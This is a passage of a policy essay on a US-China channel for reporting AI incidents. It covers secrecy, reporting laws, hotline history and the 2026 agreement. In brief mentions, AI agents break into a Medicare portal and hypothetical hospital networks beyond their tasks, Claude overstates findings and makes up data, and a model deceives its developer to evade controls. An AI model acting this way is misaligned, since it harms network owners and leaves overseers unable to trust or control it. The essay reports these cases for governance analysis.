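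A Chinese hospital can protect itself if it knows when the incident happened, how to block the agent and how to fix the flaw. But Beijing can't judge the sender's intentions without knowing the agent's task and seeing the logs and an account of the safeguards. So the details most likely to persuade Beijing are also the most likely to reveal how an American model works. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, has said that cooperation might start with limited technical exchanges that leave out sensitive details, according to EconoTimes. Such exchanges could help the hospital but would probably do less to reassure Beijing.

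Some of these secrets matter less than governments may think, because AI companies already publish a good deal about failures. In its 2025 account of the spying operation, Anthropic disclosed that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the attackers had to check its work. A foreign competitor could learn from that, but Anthropic was describing a product that anyone in a permitted country could test. Washington would have better reasons to protect details of an unreleased model, such as the agent in the Medicare case, or of a system that the military uses with classified data.

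### Whether AI accidents are a shared danger

Supporters of an AI channel often say that AI accidents differ from spying because they threaten everyone. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), says that policymakers in very different political systems worry about the same four dangers: cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, help with biological or chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control. It bases its case for cooperation on outcomes that would be "catastrophic for all of them simultaneously".

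China gains at America's expense when it steals an American plan, but neither country gains if an AI agent shuts down hospitals in both, or if a model helps terrorists design a pathogen. In the Medicare case, OpenAI had no use for a secret way into an Australian statistics portal, so it could help Australia close the flaw and lose only some of its reputation.

But even when two countries share a danger, disclosing it can hurt only one of them. If an American AI agent breaks into a Chinese network, a notice would mostly benefit China, while the American developer would face embarrassment and perhaps a lawsuit. Similarly, in the case of the Chinese ship, a clash at sea would have hurt both countries, but only the United States had secrets to protect and a mistake to admit.

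The United States and China can also agree about general dangers and still disagree about particular incidents. Each fears AI attacks on critical infrastructure but suspects the other of planning them. The shared-danger argument is strongest for terrorism and for accidents whose cause is already clear, and much weaker when an accident looks like an attack.

### Whether AI incidents inherit the secrecy of cyber incidents

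A more pessimistic view is that most serious AI incidents will be cyber incidents, and governments will keep them just as secret. The recent cases give this some support. The spying operation, the thefts by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, the Medicare breach and the attack on Hugging Face all involved breaking into networks, and American agencies issued their complaint about distillation as a cybersecurity advisory.

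These cases do not show what share of serious AI incidents will be cyber incidents. Break-ins may simply be easier to detect and document than other harms, because computer systems often keep logs. The near-boarding of the Chinese ship was not a cyber incident. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examined ten incidents, which also included an alleged plot to use the poison ricin and a wave of sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) made without the victims' consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The incidents were chosen to cover different dangers, so they do not show how common each kind is either.

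The pessimistic claim is more plausible for incidents that cross a border quickly, which are also the most likely to need urgent notice. An AI agent can reach a foreign network in seconds. Many other AI harms build up slowly or stay within one country, and Washington would have less reason to call Beijing about them.

An AI incident that is also a cyber incident may carry only some of the usual reasons for secrecy. If a state used the AI system to spy, the victim has all of those reasons to hide what it knows. If an AI agent broke into a system by accident, the flaw it exploited should still be kept secret until someone fixes it, but there may be no intelligence source to protect, because the evidence comes from the developer's own records.

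Gomez and colleagues also show why a sensible rule for international reporting may not suit rivals. They tested eight criteria for deciding which incidents need attention from other countries. The criteria placed a state's AI-assisted espionage campaign directly at the highest level, at which governments should coordinate internationally. Such coordination makes sense among the victims, but it makes little sense to include the government they suspect of running the campaign.

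### Whether governments learn of AI incidents at all

A government cannot notify another government of an incident that its own companies have not reported. A company knew about the Medicare breach weeks before any Australian official did. Participants in the exercises that Shamir and colleagues describe likewise depended on what the AI developer chose to tell them. Laws that require companies to report incidents could help, but existing laws have large gaps.

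California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents". GCSP says these include the theft of model weights and loss of control over a model, but Gomez and colleagues found that a theft of weights counts only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. Another part of the law applies only when more than 50 people die or are seriously injured, or when damage exceeds $1 billion. They found only one trigger that does not depend on confirmed harm, which applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls.

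If Chinese spies stole an American model and did nothing visible with it, the developer might therefore have no duty to report the theft to California. The Medicare breach probably did not meet the reporting triggers that require harm either, since it hurt nobody and OpenAI found no deleted data.

New York's RAISE Act gives developers about 72 hours to report an incident, according to GCSP. If the clock starts only when the company learns of the incident, as it does under most such rules, the deadline would do little to shorten a delay like the longest one in the Medicare case. And because the New York and California laws are state laws, the federal government, which would have to notify Beijing, may not hear about an incident unless state officials pass the report on. In July 2026 Congress was still debating federal reporting rules.

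The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents" to national regulators. Gomez and colleagues say that all four categories require actual harm, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. A near miss, such as an AI agent reaching a hospital's controls but changing nothing, could go unreported.

China has required providers of generative AI to report "illegal content" to the government since August 2023, as Wei and Heim note. Providers must also give users a way to report problems. A rule about illegal content does not obviously cover an agent that breaks into a foreign network. GCSP says that Chinese frameworks also require rapid reporting of serious incidents, but does not give the threshold or the deadline. In 2025 China's foreign ministry published a plan for global AI governance that supported sharing information about threats, but Wei and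 Heim were unsure how China would put this into practice.

Military accidents are another gap. Gomez and colleagues adopted the exclusions in existing rules, so they discarded a case about military AI targeting. They would probably have excluded the mistaken report about the Chinese ship too, although Beijing had more reason to hear about it than about any other recent accident. Only the US military could have reported that accident.

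Other fields show that reporting can begin before anyone is hurt. Under the World Health Organization's rules, a country must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and colleagues propose a similar list of reportable events for AI, which would include stolen weights, help with weapons of mass destruction, and a developer's loss of control over a model. In aviation, investigators examine near misses without trying to assign blame. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife in the United States are reported to the aviation regulator. However, a pilot who reports a bird strike reveals no commercial or military secrets, while an AI company that reports a near miss might, so AI companies may be much slower to report voluntarily.

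## Whether a channel is used when relations are bad, and what the 2026 AI channel contains

Suppose an American official learns that a US company's AI agent has broken into a Chinese hospital network, and decides to warn Beijing. The warning helps only if someone there answers the call. Chinese officials have left American calls unanswered in several past crises, including one that began with an American mistake. Contacts that are less political have a better record, although China has suspended some of those too.

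### Calls that nobody answered

Calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after two incidents, according to Elmgren and Koh. In May 1999, during the war over Kosovo, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The US government said its planners had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island, where China held its 24 crew members for 11 days.

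The Belgrade case is close to the kind of situation an AI channel is meant for. One government had, by its own account, made a lethal mistake and wanted to explain it before the other concluded that it was deliberate. The hotline that the two leaderships had set up only the year before did not help.

Calls on the Defense Telephone Link, which the two militaries set up in 2008, also require 48 hours' notice. The line went unused in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and again in February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had drifted across the country. China did not formally suspend the line either time, but it retaliated for Pelosi's visit by cancelling several other military talks, which Elmgren and Koh say made the line effectively unusable. After the balloon incident, the American defence secretary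 asked for a call, and China's defence ministry declined, saying the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for one.

A faster phone line would not have changed that answer, because in 2023, at least, refusing to talk was a way of protesting. The silences of 1999 and 2001 are harder to interpret, because Chinese officials may have been unwilling to speak before their leaders had settled on a position. Chinese strategists have also compared crisis lines to seat belts that encourage a driver to speed. They worry that the United States can fly spy planes near China's coast at less risk if it can always call to explain. The same worry could apply to AI, because an American company would have less reason to restrain its AI agents if a quick notice from Washington reliably settled any dispute over what they did in Chinese networks.

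Bad relations do not always prevent use of the defence line, however. Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, describes its reported use in 2020, when relations were very poor and American officials learned that the PLA was worried about a surprise attack before the US election. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, allegedly told his Chinese counterpart that he would call ahead if the United States were going to attack. But Beijing wanted this reassurance, whereas taking a call in 2023 would have weakened its public protest.

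Ruhl also notes that most crisis communications are classified, so the public cases may not be typical. A refused call embarrasses only the side that refused it, and American officials have often told reporters about refusals. A call that quietly cleared up a misunderstanding might never become public. The public record is therefore good evidence that Beijing sometimes refuses to talk in a crisis, but not of how often it does.

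### Contacts that lasted longer

The two militaries also hold regular talks on safety at sea under the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA) of 1998. Officers discuss recent encounters between their ships and aircraft and how to avoid collisions. The US command responsible for the Pacific leads the American side. China cancelled the talks in August 2022 as part of its response to Pelosi's visit, and they resumed in Hawaii in April 2024.

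The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank where Elmgren works, treats these talks as a model for AI. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, argues that Washington and Beijing can sustain a dialogue if meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in it. The MMCA's history supports a slightly weaker claim. Regular meetings on a narrow subject did not keep the talks going in 2022, but the two militaries had a familiar arrangement to return to two years later. The cyber dialogue of 2015 to 2017, by contrast, never resumed.

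The MMCA is also a poor guide to how a channel would be used in an emergency, because its officers mostly review encounters after they happen. Their talks have not made the encounters safe. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, a period that included most of the suspension of the talks.

Cooperation has been easier on subjects that embarrass neither government. In 2011 the EastWest Institute and the Internet Society of China brought together experts from both countries to recommend ways for network operators to reduce spam. The project produced its recommendations and then ended, without being interrupted by a political dispute. But its members were not acting for their governments, and they exchanged advice on good practice, which is much less sensitive than information about a particular break-in.

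There is little public evidence of what the US and Chinese national response teams have sent each other, though they would seem the natural place for further exchanges. CNCERT/CC, the Chinese team, has a steadier relationship with its Japanese and South Korean counterparts. The three teams signed an agreement on handling incidents in 2011 and began annual meetings in 2013, when China and Japan were in a bitter dispute over islands. Engineers can evidently keep meeting while their governments quarrel, provided the governments allow it. It is less certain whether Beijing would allow the same freedom in contacts with the United States, which it regards as a much greater threat in cyberspace.

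Police cooperation has produced more visible results. When the two presidents met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi said that cooperation on telephone and online fraud, narcotics, and the return of illegal immigrants had brought positive results, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In September, the Chinese foreign ministry's list of summit outcomes had mentioned dozens of arrests in drug cases in the two countries.

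But China has also used police cooperation as leverage. In August 2022 it suspended cooperation on drugs, transnational crime, the return of illegal immigrants and legal assistance in criminal cases, as well as climate talks. Cooperation on drugs resumed only after Xi met President Joe Biden in November 2023. None of these subjects concerned Taiwan, and civilian agencies handled most of them.

### The American line to Moscow

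The United States and Russia set up a channel for cyber incidents in June 2013. Obama and President Vladimir Putin agreed that their response teams would exchange technical information about malicious software and that a direct telephone line would connect the White House's cyber coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council. Each government could also send questions about cyber incidents through its Nuclear Risk Reduction Center. These centres had exchanged written notices about missiles and arms control since the 1980s and had staff on duty around the clock.

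The two presidents also created a working group on cyber threats. It stopped in 2014, when Washington suspended its parent commission after Russia seized Crimea. The link between the centres survived, and the Obama administration used it on 31 October 2016, about a week before the US presidential election, to warn Moscow about election interference. American officials described the Russian reply as non-committal.

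There is no good evidence that the warning restrained Russia. But Russia received it and replied, even though relations between the two governments were terrible. The centres' staff regularly handled ordinary messages, so neither government had to decide during a crisis whether to answer.

The messages were also in writing, which matters more for notifications than for negotiations. A Chinese minister who takes an American telephone call has agreed to a conversation. If the notice is written, a duty officer in Beijing can receive it and pass it to the engineers, and the minister can still refuse all contact in public as a protest.

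### How the two governments agreed on an AI channel

The first official talks on AI risks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and did not go well. The United States sent technical experts, led by officials from the White House and the State Department, while China sent political and foreign policy officials. The Brookings Institution analysis *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

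MacCarthy and Schonander think Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos in April 2026 was the turning point in restarting the talks. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model.

After Trump visited Beijing in mid-May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on good practice to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the presidents had agreed to start a government-to-government dialogue on AI. The White House had not yet formally announced one, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*.

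Bessent expected discussions on the protocol to begin within four to eight weeks, but the two sides did not hold high-level talks until September. Two sources told Reuters that Bessent would lead talks on AI safety in mid-September, while a White House official denied that any such meeting was planned (GDN Online's *US and China gear up for AI safety talks*).

On 20 September, about 18 weeks after Trump's visit, Bessent met China's vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to be national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, also took part and said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips, the topic Beijing had most consistently wanted to discuss. China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, called the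 talks "not bad", but the Chinese side did not say whether it accepted the proposal.

Five days later the two governments announced that they had agreed. The White House published the American text in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September, and the Chinese list of outcomes followed on 26 September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant lines from both.

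| Subject | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
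| Channel | The countries agreed to establish one "for SI incidents" | The countries agree to establish one "for AI incidents" |

The American and Chinese texts are similar enough to suggest a common draft, as in 2015. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said both sides had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text, however, uses "AI" throughout. This difference does little practical harm as long as both governments mean the same technology, but it shows that each will describe the same agreement in its own way. That could be a bigger problem with a word such as "serious".

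The texts are also vaguer than the American proposal. Bessent had suggested notices about incidents that amount to national security events. The published texts refer only to "incidents" and do not mention notification. A channel for "communication" could carry notices, complaints or questions, and neither government promises to send anything.

A separate item on the Chinese list is that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, calls the one-page Chinese statement "light on details". It quotes Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, who saw the emphasis on working-level contact as an effort to make the current stability more durable.

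Bessent described the plan again in a speech in New York on 10 November. Lawder and Freifeld (2026) report in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping people in command of the technology. He said they had agreed to set up a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. That is closer to his original proposal than the September texts are, but more than six weeks after the summit he was still describing an agreement to set up a channel.

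Bessent had said the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November would advance the dialogue. There, Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks, and the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in the same city that he opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). It is unclear whether officials held a separate AI exchange that month, or whether anyone had yet connected the channel.

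The presidents were friendly in Shenzhen but left large disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The next day, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) cited analysts who thought that new American restrictions on AI chips, among other things, could threaten the truce. Relations may therefore worsen before the channel is fully working.

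### What the two governments have not settled

If an American company discovered its AI agent inside a health network in Guangdong and told the US government, the government would have to decide whether to use the new AI channel with China.

It would first need to know whether the incident is serious enough. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear in September which incidents would qualify, and Christopher LaRoche's article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* raised the same concern before the November talks. Under Elmgren and Koh's proposed definition, an event would count if an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This sensibly excludes a model that slowly gets worse at its job, but it would probably also exclude the agent in Guangdong if the agent had only read some records. Beijing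 might take that very seriously if its own engineers discovered it. The false report about the Chinese ship is also hard to classify, because it nearly led to an armed boarding but only required a few officials to stop the operation.

A lower threshold would cover such near misses and give the channel more routine traffic, but officials might hesitate to report minor failures to a competitor. One compromise would be a high threshold for urgent notices, plus a periodic summary of lesser incidents that companies have already made public.

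The official would then need to know whom to contact. Neither September text names an agency, and the people who negotiated the agreement were mainly responsible for finance and trade. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead for the United States, with technical support from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's main point of contact with developers of advanced AI. For China, they suggest that the foreign ministry work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's leading AI regulator, or that the regulator lead so that notices reach engineers sooner.

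Pairing diplomats with engineers would address the mismatch in Geneva, but the same mismatch might recur. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour that China was considering sending Cai Qi, one of the Communist Party's most senior leaders, to the first meeting. He could speak with authority, but handling a notice about a malfunctioning agent requires someone who can read a server log.

The content of a notice is also undecided. Elmgren and Koh want the two sides to agree on a template and point to several existing systems for classifying AI incidents. Ruhl goes further and proposes that the governments announce major training runs and the deployment of new military AI systems in advance. He takes the idea from a 1971 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to report nuclear accidents and to warn of some missile launches. But announcing a large training run would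 give away more than announcing a missile launch, because the other side can see a launch anyway and mostly cannot see a training run. Borghard and Lonergan's doubts about notifying a rival of cyber exercises apply here too.

Neither text sets a deadline. "As soon as possible" would give little guidance to a company whose lawyers are still reading the logs. It might be more realistic to require a very short notice within hours, with a contact and confirmation that something has happened, and to allow days for the details.

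Nobody has announced what happens after one side sends a notice. If Beijing asked for the agent's logs, the two texts would not oblige Washington to answer. Even in the weak 2015 cyber agreement, the two governments promised to respond in a timely way and to meet to review how well each side had done.

### Competing designs

IAPS has made the most detailed proposals. Elmgren and Koh propose a voluntary channel for factual notices without attribution. Civilian agencies would run it and keep it working through regular non-emergency exchanges. It would cover dangers that both countries face, such as accidents, misuse by criminals and terrorists, and theft of a model by a third party. Incidents that analysts attribute to a hostile state would go elsewhere.

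In the later report, Godek and Elmgren make incident notices part of a standing dialogue. Officials would use it to agree on definitions, regularly share information about AI risks and their own countries' rules, set notification procedures, and consult after an incident to review it. The dialogue would have military and non-military subgroups and include people from industry. This differs considerably from the civilian channel in the earlier proposal.

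MacCarthy and Schonander want more modest talks, in which technical experts would meet often to compare how they test models and reduce risks, without bargaining over concessions. They allow for a commitment to get in touch between meetings if something urgent happens. They reject a proposal by the industry analyst Paul Triolo for a "crisis management mechanism" with agreed red lines, because they think the two governments do not yet trust each other enough. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, goes further than Triolo and hopes for agreements that would constrain AI development in both countries. Talks that require larger concessions would more closely resemble the arms control negotiations that MacCarthy and Schonander want to avoid.

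Erica Lonergan, who co-wrote the 2018 study of cyber confidence-building measures, regards the new channel as another such measure. In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), she stresses that it would not slow either country's AI development or change the balance of power, and that it has no means of enforcement or verification. It might still reduce the risk of accidental war. By this standard, a channel that carried two honest notices in a decade could be a success even if the rivalry over AI got worse.

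Sceptics doubt that the governments would send even those two. Each government has suspected that warnings about AI are a trick to help the other. Trump called fears that AI threatens humanity a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage, ChinaTechNews reports, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed Amodei's warnings as "fearmongering" intended to help the United States. Both governments have since softened their language. But Asia Times reports that, before the September summit, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage.

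Elmgren and Koh reply that the two governments' fears are becoming more alike. China's 2025 national emergency plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, and Xi has spoken of technology getting out of control. Elmgren and Koh argue that if both sides think they benefit from the channel, neither has a reason to make its use conditional on other demands. This plausibly explains why the two governments agreed to a channel, but it is less convincing as a reason they would keep using one. Both also had strong reasons to avoid a military clash in 2001 and 2023, and Beijing still refused to talk.

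### How the proposed features fit the record

The evidence is strongest for routine use. The American link with Moscow worked in 2016 partly because its staff exchanged messages constantly, and the MMCA came back partly because both militaries were used to it. Regular tests also catch ordinary failures. If a Chinese engineer changes jobs and nobody tests the channel for a year, American notices could go to a dead address for most of that year. A monthly test would shorten that to a few weeks. The recipient also needs someone on duty at weekends. In the 2026 Medicare breach, OpenAI's email sat unread for almost 36 hours.

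A dedicated channel should avoid the 48-hour notice that the Defense Telephone Link requires. Ruhl's cheaper option, an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on the existing hotlines, would keep that delay and the habit of leaving the lines unanswered as a protest.

Having civilian agencies run the channel may protect it from suspension only a little. Elmgren and Koh argue that military institutions are especially likely to have their contacts cut off for political reasons, and China did cancel military talks in 2022. But it suspended cooperation on drugs, crime and climate in the same announcement, and in 2014 it suspended a cyber working group led by diplomats. Keeping the channel out of the news may help more, since suspending an obscure technical exchange is a weak way to show displeasure. The 2026 channel is already at a disadvantage because two presidents announced it and newspapers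 compared it to the Cold War's red telephone.

The AI channel's origin in trade talks is another weakness. Bessent and Greer kept chip controls off the agenda, as MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended, but they were also negotiating tariffs with the same Chinese counterparts. In September the presidents extended their tariff truce by only two months. If the truce collapses, Beijing could easily suspend AI contacts unless different people are running them by then.

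Either government could ignore a voluntary channel without breaking a promise, just as China left the defence line dormant without formally suspending it. A voluntary channel still seems reasonable for first notices. Neither side could detect most violations of a binding duty, because it would not know about the incidents the other had kept quiet, and a voluntary channel gives Beijing less to bargain over. A firmer promise might be worth having for acknowledgements, since a sender can easily tell whether one has arrived.

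Leaving out attribution would keep disputes like those over Volt Typhoon out of the channel. But excluding hostile incidents attributed to a state would also exclude some of the most dangerous cases. If an AI system shut down power stations in Ohio and Washington suspected the PLA, the two governments would urgently need to talk, but they could not use the proposed channel to discuss the incident.

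Little would be lost for network defense, because the PLA would already know about its own attack. The greater difficulty comes at the start of an incident, when nobody knows who is responsible. Suppose Washington sends a notice on the first day saying the cause is unknown, and by the third day analysts suspect a Chinese ministry. If officials then move the case to another channel and stop sending updates, Beijing can infer from the silence that it is under suspicion. The two governments could reduce this problem by promising only a first notice and making updates optional, so silence afterwards would be normal.

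The rule should also distinguish attacks by a state from accidents for which a state is responsible. The false report about the Chinese ship came from the US military, but it was a mistake, and Beijing would have needed to know that if American forces had boarded. A purely civilian channel might have no one who knew about the operation or had permission to discuss it. The military subgroup in Godek and Elmgren's version handles this better, but it includes the institutions whose contacts Beijing has most often cut.

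Elmgren and Koh would handle state-attributed incidents "through other mechanisms". At present those are mainly the two hotlines, which have the worst record of going unanswered. The American warning to Moscow in 2016 shows that a channel built for technical notices can also carry a private accusation. But using the AI channel for accusations might discourage Chinese engineers from answering later notices about ordinary accidents, which is a good reason to keep accusations out of it. Communication about the incidents most likely to start a war would then depend on the crisis memorandum that the two militaries promised in September, and on whether Beijing answers the hotlines.
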